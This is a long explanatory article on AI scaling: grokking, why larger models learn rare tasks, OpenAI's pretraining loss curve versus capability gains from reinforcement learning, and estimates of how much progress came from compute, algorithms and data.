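Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out what such a network does when it adds. It treats each number as an angle, as if on a clock face, and combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The network does this for several clocks that turn at different speeds, and outputs the answer that fits them all best. So it first stored answers, much like the lookup table of three-digit sums, and later calculated them. The parts that calculate had been growing steadily long before the test score improved. A sudden gain in behaviour can therefore come from a gradual change inside the network, even when the new ability is different in kind.

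Power's networks trained on a small table of problems thousands of times, while a language model usually trains on most of its text once or a few times, so it was unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining. Du and colleagues suggested that it could, since a model may have fully learned one pattern, such as addition, while it is still far from learning its training text as a whole.

### Why larger models learn rare tasks

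*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) asks why a small model fails at a task that it has enough parameters to do. It starts from the scaling laws, in which unlimited text can't make up for too small a network. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach Chinchilla's loss, however much text it was trained on. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for unlimited text, but it suggests that the data contains things that only a larger model will learn.

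Huang and colleagues trained toy networks on 32 simple prediction tasks at once, some common and some rare. Each task depended on several features of the input. A network with N units learned roughly the N most useful features, where a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by its importance to that task. Narrow networks therefore used all their units for the common tasks, and only wide ones learned a task that made up 0.25% of the examples. Training the narrow networks for ten times as long did not help. In the quantization model, networks also learn common skills before rare ones, but Huang and colleagues add a mechanism that explains why the rare ones can remain unlearned.

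A small network can fail to learn a rare task because of what researchers call an update-and-forget loop. When the network meets an example of the task, training adjusts its parameters slightly in the right direction. The next examples all come from common tasks, on which a small network still makes many errors. Large errors cause large adjustments to the same parameters, and these erase what the network learned from the rare example before another one arrives.

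The simplest case is a network with one unit and two tasks, one common and one rare. Let η be the size of each training step. After a rare example turns the unit slightly towards the rare task, each common example multiplies that turn by about 1 − 2η. If η is 0.01 and 100 common examples come before the next rare one, 0.98^100, or about 13%, of the turn is left. With a second unit, each task can have its own. Larger networks avoid this loss in a similar way. They have enough units to learn the common tasks almost completely, so common examples produce only small errors and therefore small adjustments. What the network learns from one rare example then lasts until the next, so the learning accumulates.

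Huang and colleagues checked this by presenting the same number of rare examples in clumps up to 1,280 steps apart. Narrow networks learned the rare task at each clump and forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept most of what they had learned.

They then repeated the work with real language models. They trained five sizes of OLMo, an open family of models, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two tasks that could not occur in that text by chance. For these, they picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by one of two label words, which indicated whether the first number was smaller. In the addition task, two tokens were followed by a third whose number was the sum of the first two, wrapping around at 100. Each task had 10,000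 possible pairs, and the models trained on only half of them.

The rate varied from about 1,000 examples per batch (the text used in one training step) to one example every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a model saw only about 5,000 examples in a full run of 50,000 steps. Larger models could learn rarer tasks. They also succeeded on pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the rule. In the addition task, success on unseen pairs came by grokking, and only in the larger models and at the higher rates.

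When each batch contained 10 to 100 comparison examples, models with equal loss on ordinary text did about equally well, whatever their size. When each batch contained only one, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving, so a larger model did better than a smaller one with the same general loss. Du and colleagues' finding that loss predicts ability regardless of model size may therefore hold only for skills that are common enough in the training text, because a rare skill barely affects a loss averaged over billions of tokens.

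Measurements inside the models fit the proposed mechanism. Huang and colleagues compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed the relevant units with the direction required for the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity swung widely around 0.10, so ordinary text kept disturbing those units. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it was practically zero. A model that had mastered the comparison task also arranged the 100 tokens in order along a single line. When the researchers replaced one token's position on that line with another's, the model's answer changed to match in 96% of cases. This shows that the model used the order to answer, which is evidence that it had gained a new skill and that it applied a rule (sense B).

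Performance on two artificial tasks in models of at most 4 billion parameters is very different from a frontier model's knowledge of chemistry or law. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained on far more text than usual. They regard the OLMo results as supporting evidence for one of several reasons why size helps.

The study partly supports both sides of the dispute. Larger networks learned rules that smaller ones never did from the same text, so more of the same input did yield new skills. But the small networks were still capable of these skills, and most could learn the comparison task if they saw it often enough. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model a task more often may take fewer resources than making the model larger. That works for a skill that a developer has chosen in advance, but it can't work for every rare skill at once, because giving one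 skill a larger share of the training text leaves less for the others. A larger network can learn many rare skills from the same text, including ones that nobody has thought to list.

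## What loss leaves out: frontier models and reinforcement learning

The experiments on thresholds and rare tasks used models much smaller than those that companies sell. Outsiders had almost no loss figures for frontier models, the most capable of their time, until OpenAI published its own in November 2026. Over the nearly three years those figures cover, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly fell while the models became far more capable. Much of that progress came from reinforcement learning, which changes what a model can do without improving its score at predicting text.

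### OpenAI's loss curve

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed that AI companies track progress by the loss of their base models, as he does with OpenAI's own code. He links each drop in loss to a new ability. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps, which led OpenAI to train models specifically for reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came once the loss fell below 0.8.

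Mathematics is his best case because the test stayed the same while the models changed. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But that model presumably also had newer post-training, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of the post-training from that of the lower loss. Nearly everything about the models improved together over these years, so almost any measure of progress would have reached a new value just before the breakthrough.

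Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would give the right token a probability of about 50%, but he says he doesn't know what they will be. That makes his forecast hard to refute, since any impressive new skill would fit it. Van Adrichem and colleagues, by contrast, predicted a score on a named test.

He lists four weaknesses of loss as a shared measure:

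- Companies train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, above all reasoning in written steps.
- Nobody knows the floor, E in the Chinchilla formula.

Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to judge how much a given improvement matters. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the reducible loss. If it were 0.70, the same drop would have removed 71%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, with smaller improvements in loss bringing larger gains in intelligence.

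Losses can be hard to compare even within one company, because loss is an average per token and OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new method needs 10% fewer tokens for the same code. A model that predicts the code as well as before would have the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.90 would rise to 1.00. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Companies can avoid the problem by dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes, or by using the same test and tokens. Microsoft took the second approach, with OpenAI's permission, and reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

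The curve bends in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would need about three years to get from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's next range at the older rate, and about five months at the newer one.

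Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI's test set is fairly small. Pachocki treats the acceleration as real and attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to AI systems doing the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, similarly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. On that account, the steep part of the curve is partly catching up, and there is no reason to expect it to stay so steep. The explanation fits the dates well, but gw presents it only as the default hypothesis.

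### Equal loss, unequal ability

The reply from Anthropic came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who had led the team behind the scaling laws of 2020. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he pointed out that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence is a comparison of four OpenAI models, for which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives these figures:

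| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. The method gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and looks for the values that best explain all the results. In its simplest form, the expected score is

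1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Since the scale connects benchmarks to one another, a model doesn't have to take all of them. The units are arbitrary, as with IQ, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 can't be read as a percentage. The order of the models is more meaningful.

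GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores are far apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Some of the rest may come from the longer reasoning that o1 and o3 do before answering, although reinforcement learning also taught them to use that extra time well. Kaplan found the same pattern in his own company's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

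GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, which is a problem for ranking models by loss alone. However, OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason at length. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it also answered without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. So loss may rank models well when their post-training is similar. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added about twice as many points between GPT-4o and o3 as better pretraining added between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

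Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge, which fits these figures. Pachocki holds the same view. Whether a model gains anything new by merely accessing what it already knows is a separate question, which researchers dispute.

### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that AI companies were disappointed with the results of larger pretraining runs. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In January, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond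 the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI released Orion the following month as GPT-4.5.

The reports mixed up two problems. Loss might have fallen less than the scaling laws predicted, or it might have fallen as predicted while the model was less useful than people had hoped. OpenAI's figures now allow a rough check. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. By Hoffmann's published constants, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The floor for loss on OpenAI's code must be below 0.76, because a later model reached that value, so GPT-4's reducible loss was at least 0.15. GPT-4.5 should therefore have reached 0.865 or lower, but it reached 0.876.

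That is a slight shortfall, and the calculation is too crude to show that the scaling law failed. It uses constants fitted to ordinary web text in 2022, and the different tokens alone could account for the gap. But the calculation does make a wall unlikely, if a wall means that ten times the compute brings almost nothing.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

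METR measures a model's ability by the length of the programming tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. A few months later GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours, about 90 times as long as GPT-4, although on OpenAI's curve its base model was little better than GPT-4's at predicting code. The estimate for the next leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved too many of METR's hardest tasks to be measured precisely. METR's tasks are also well defined and checkable by computer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the estimates may overstate progress on messier work.

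Raschka writes that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning. That is generous to the models OpenAI released between 2023 and the end of 2025, whose loss was close to flat. But the fall in loss to 0.76 in 2026 shows that the plateau wasn't a limit of the method. The disappointment people reported in 2024 was mostly justified for the models of the time, but it was wrong to infer that AI progress as a whole was about to stall. Anyone using the critics' argument has to consider that when one input stops growing, developers can move their effort to another.

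### How reinforcement learning works on checkable tasks

The reinforcement learning behind the reasoning models uses tasks that a program can check. One round of a common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes like this:

1. The model receives a task and writes a group of separate attempts, for example 16. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
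2. The checking program gives each attempt a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become more probable and those in attempts with negative scores less probable.
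5. The adjusted model goes on to new tasks and writes new attempts.

Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. If checking its own work or trying a second approach leads to more right answers, the model learns to do so more often. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a base model trained this way, without any human-written solutions, improved its score from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its solutions also grew much longer during training.

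The model learns nothing from a task that is far too hard or far too easy. When all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the average, so the adjustment is zero. If the model would solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%, so about 98 groups in 100 use computing time without changing the model. When an attempt does succeed, the adjustment makes every token in it more probable, including any harmless mistakes. Only averaging over many attempts separates the useful steps from the rest.

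This is why reinforcement learning needs so much data. If a developer has 100,000 tasks and the model makes 1,000 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates a trillion tokens, more than GPT-3 was pretrained on. Generating that text takes computing power, but the tasks and the programs that check the answers are harder to obtain. Large collections of both already existed for mathematics and programming, but in law or medicine experts have to write the problems and decide what counts as a good answer.

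How much data a model needs depends heavily on what it can already do. In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. One problem can't teach algebra and geometry, so the model must already have had most of the necessary skill. Rulin Shao and colleagues got a similar result by giving a larger Qwen mathematics model random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right. It improved by 21 percentage points, apparently because the training strengthened its already helpful habit of reasoning in computer code. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

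### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Those two results suggest that reinforcement learning draws out what pretraining has put in. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested that idea with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

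1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical test has five easy problems and five hard ones. The base model solves each easy problem in 40% of its attempts and each hard one in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves each easy problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the hard ones.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
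| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model looks more than twice as good as the base model when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 16 or more. This is because training made the model more reliable over a narrower range of problems, which no longer includes the hard ones that the base model can solve.

Yue and colleagues repeatedly found this crossing in open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one programming test, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 23.8% to 28.1%. With 128 attempts, the base model solved about 50% and the trained model 42.8%. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it could readily have done so. Training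 a model on solutions written by a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve, which fits the idea that new skills have to come from outside the model.

One weakness of the test is that a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning among them. Xumeng Wen and colleagues disagreed about how common valid reasoning was. They counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning sound. On this stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on mathematics competitions however many attempts each had. Lucky guessing is a much smaller problem in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes a good set of tests.

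Calling an ability "already present" can also be misleading, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. With enough attempts, it would eventually write any proof. If the base model would need a billion attempts to find a solution and the trained model needs two, it is true but unhelpful to say that training only drew the solution out. The test is informative about ability only when k is small enough for someone to make that many attempts.

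Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia thought earlier studies had stopped training too soon. In ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The training keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, so they periodically updated that copy to let the model keep moving away from its starting point. The trained model regularly solved some puzzles that the original didn't solve in any of its attempts. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, training barely improved the score with many attempts or even lowered it, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

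The starting model in ProRL had already learned from the solutions of a much larger reasoning model, and nobody knows everything in its training data. Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by inventing the skills themselves. They taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two of them in a row. The model learned to do this and could also chain more operations than the training problems required. Ordinary training on correct worked solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning on single operations didn't help with chains either, so the training problems had to require the new skill.

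An experiment by Charlie Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, published in December 2025, helps explain why the studies disagree. They built reasoning problems from scratch, so they knew exactly what their models had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the problems were slightly too hard for it. It only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and achieved little on problems that were much too hard. Models could carry a skill over to a new setting only if they had seen at least a little of that setting in pretraining.

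We would expect this from how the method works, because a model gets no signal from problems it always solves or never solves. Short training on familiar mathematics, which is what most of the early studies used, mostly sharpens existing skills. Longer training on progressively harder problems can combine skills the base model has into ones it had no practical chance of showing. DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how far such training can go. In 2017 it started chess with random moves and no human games, and after 44 million games against itself it played better than the best existing chess program. Because AlphaZero played itself, it always had an opponent of the right strength, whereas language models need a person or a program to supply the next harder problems.

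### How the gains grow with compute

For years developers could predict the return on pretraining but had nothing similar for reinforcement learning. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) looking for a formula, and described the result in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the compute C grows:

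R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model then scores 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 20,000 and 57% after 100,000, and it never passes 60% however long it trains.

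The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half stayed close to the prediction. Many of the choices that specialists argue about, such as how to average the scores, mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Calculating the last layer of the network with more decimal places raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the program that generated the attempts and the one that adjusted the parameters had been calculating slightly different probabilities for each token. Some methods that were ahead early in training had lower ceilings and ended up behind, so researchers who rely on a small experiment can choose the wrong method.

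A larger pretrained model also had a higher ceiling, and it needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to pass the final score of a model with 8 billion parameters. Zelin Tan and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, and also found that larger models learned more from the same amount of training. Up to a point, repeating good problems worked nearly as well as adding new ones, which somewhat eases the need for data. If these findings hold at the frontier, better pretraining raises what reinforcement learning can achieve, an effect that Kaplan's comparison of models with equal loss doesn't measure.

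A ceiling in one of these curves applies only to a particular model, method and set of problems, and a developer can start a new curve by changing any of them. The compute required may be a more pressing limit. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that reinforcement learning compute had to increase about 10,000 times to bring the same improvement as letting the model think 100 times longer. This ratio is very approximate because the charts cover a single competition and have no units on their compute axes.

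The first increases still added little to total training compute, because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, which the company xAI indicated was already true of its Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times larger. Some of the rapid progress after 2024 therefore came from a scale-up that developers can't repeat with so little extra compute.

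## Whether the gains came from scale or from new ideas

Reasoning models used more computing power than earlier models, but they also depended on the idea of training them on tasks that a program can check. Most advances in deep learning combine resources and ideas in this way. Testing the critics' second premise, that the gains came from more data and compute and not from new concepts, requires separating the two. Researchers usually try to do this by estimating how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. Their estimates of the yearly reduction range from less than twofold to 60-fold.

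### The Bitter Lesson

People who credit scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective by a large margin. He argued that a researcher's budget hardly changes during one project, so the best way to improve a program in that time is to build in what people know about the subject. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a few years later far more of it is available, so a more general program that can use it performs better.

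Sutton wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping and even held back further progress. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, some teams programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to teams whose statistical methods used less knowledge of speech and much more calculation.

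When he writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation," he is objecting to building a person's understanding of a subject into a program, not to new ideas in general. He wants researchers to build in only methods for finding things out. The two methods he recommends, search and learning, are themselves ideas, and so were the statistical models that won the speech contest. He also allows that modern vision networks have some knowledge built in, such as convolution, which applies the same small feature detector to every part of an image. The essay therefore supports premise (2) only if "concepts" means concepts about subjects such as chess or grammar and excludes concepts about how to learn.

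Sutton's history is also somewhat oversimplified. Deep Blue won by searching, but it also depended on features that people devised for scoring positions. And because Sutton measured nothing, his essay doesn't show how much of any gain came from computation.

### Measuring an idea in units of compute

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach the same result as an old one.

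Chinchilla and Gopher provide an example. DeepMind trained both with about the same compute, but divided it differently between model size and text. Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla formula gives Gopher a reducible loss of 0.181 and Chinchilla 0.156. Under that formula, reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, so the better division is worth

(0.181 / 0.156)^(1/0.178) ≈ 2.3

A developer could thus have matched Gopher with less than half the compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* lists some larger gains. The transformer beat a network from three years earlier at translating English into French, using 61 times less compute. AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, to reach the same level.

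To estimate the overall rate for language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They took the Chinchilla equation and let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year:

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

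Here t is the date in years, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. They left out the floor, E, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did.

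The fit uses the date to account for any improvement that size and data can't explain, so it doesn't identify the particular ideas behind it. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents of the scaling law could differ or change over time, and some of these predicted new data about as well. Their results therefore can't distinguish a steady flow of improvements from a few improvements that become more valuable as models grow.

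*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* held test results fixed instead of loss, and put the rate at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI placed 179 models on one scale of ability using 38 benchmarks, and estimated how much of the rise in ability came from extra compute and how much from better software. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ten times the compute adds 0.5 points of ability, and that models trained with equal compute improve by 0.4 points a year. A year of better software then adds as much ability as multiplying compute by 10^(0.4/0.5), or about 6.3.

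Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, published a much higher figure, also in December 2025. He estimated that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has, might be as fast as 60-fold a year.

The three estimates differ partly because they hold different things fixed. Benchmark scores reflect post-training, unlike loss on Wikipedia text, and developers work hard to raise those scores. The estimates also cover different models. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend through a broad collection, whereas a catch-up estimate tracks the model that reaches each level with the least training compute. That model may have learned from the answers of a stronger one, whose training compute isn't counted.

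The highest rate, 60-fold a year, can't hold for long. After three years, a result that had taken 10^25 FLOP would take about 5 × 10^19, or about a 6,000th of the compute used to train the largest GPT-3 model. At 2.8-fold a year, the same result would take about 4 × 10^23. The catch-up figure may well describe how fast models trained with less compute match those trained with more over a year or two, but it is a poor measure of how fast new ideas improve the most capable models.

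### Few changes, and most of the gain at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for inventions that might explain why the residual, the part of the gains that scale doesn't explain, grows every year. At first they found far too few.

Researchers started with a small modern transformer and swapped its components for older ones, such as the formula inside each unit, the way numbers are rescaled between layers, and the optimiser, which decides how each training step changes the parameters. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, and including the switch to the transformer itself, they came to a factor of 21.7, but a network with all of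 them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design.

They multiplied this by published estimates for changes they had not tested: 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total gain came to a factor of about 76. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a factor of 22,000 over the same period, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

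Gundlach and colleagues found most of it by testing models at different scales. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the standard network for text before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer processes each token using information taken directly from earlier ones. They trained both designs at a series of sizes, up to 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. The transformer's loss, a measure of its prediction error, fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the fitted curves gives a gap of about 77 times at the compute typical of 2017 and 352 times at that of 2023.

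A little algebra shows how one invention can keep paying out. Let the reducible loss fall as C^−p with the old design and as C^−q with the new one, where q is larger than p. To match an old network trained with compute C, the new design needs an amount proportional to C^(p/q), so its compute-equivalent gain grows as

C^(1 − p/q)

If p/q were 0.8, the gain would rise tenfold whenever compute rose 100,000-fold, without anyone inventing anything in the meantime.

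The refinements to the transformer since 2017, by contrast, gave a roughly constant gain at every size the researchers tested, since a transformer with older components followed almost the same slope as a modern one. For 2023, the move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla's division of compute 3.7 and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together before rounding, these come to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, which gives 72% for the transformer and 16% for Chinchilla.

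Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that someone who compares each new model with an LSTM sees the gap widen every year and can mistake one algorithm running on more compute for a series of new algorithms. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM as budgets grow, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

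So the credit can't be divided cleanly between scale and new ideas. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was a factor of about eight with the compute of a small experiment, but 352 with the compute of 2023. The larger gain required both the new design and the extra compute, most of which an LSTM would have wasted.

That number is an extrapolation. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP, while the estimate for 2023 refers to 1.3 × 10^22. Over that range, a small error in either slope becomes a large error in the estimate. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the present figure. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The present total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap might come from data,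 from many small improvements or from errors in either estimate. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than any of the multipliers.

### Better methods or better text

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Nearly a year later, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly compared the gains from better data with those from better ways of building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in, for example, the optimiser, the starting values of the parameters and the way the network represents word order. The first collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The later ones draw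 on the whole web, and their developers use much more sophisticated filters. Some train a separate classifier to predict which pages will make a model better.

They then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 text and the reverse. Their largest compute budget was 10^19 FLOP, enough for a model of about 290 million parameters at Chinchilla's ratio. They couldn't compare losses, because a model predicts text best when it resembles the text it was trained on. Instead, they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and repeated runs to reduce the noise.

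At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in training text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new.

If the factors multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At Ho and colleagues' rate it would have been more than 500-fold. The low figure is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' work, since the experiment starts after the transformer was introduced and uses very little compute. The two studies disagree about data, because Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from it at no more than 3-fold, although they called that estimate highly uncertain. The newest data collections may be better, and the choice of test may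 also favour data. If developers choose web pages that raise scores on multiple-choice benchmarks, a comparison that uses such benchmarks will favour the data they chose.

Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was making large amounts of compute usable. As networks and chip clusters grow, the corrections that training sends back through the layers can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. Many well-known improvements removed one of these obstacles. A fix that stops a huge run from failing doesn't help a small run that would have succeeded anyway, so an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't show its benefit.

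They also expect better data to matter less for large models. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn what is useful from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective collection. This problem is serious for frontier models, some of which, according to Patel and Han, train on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio recommends. Both their warnings suggest that the balance between data and models could be quite different at 10^25 FLOP, and nobody has published the same experiment at that size.

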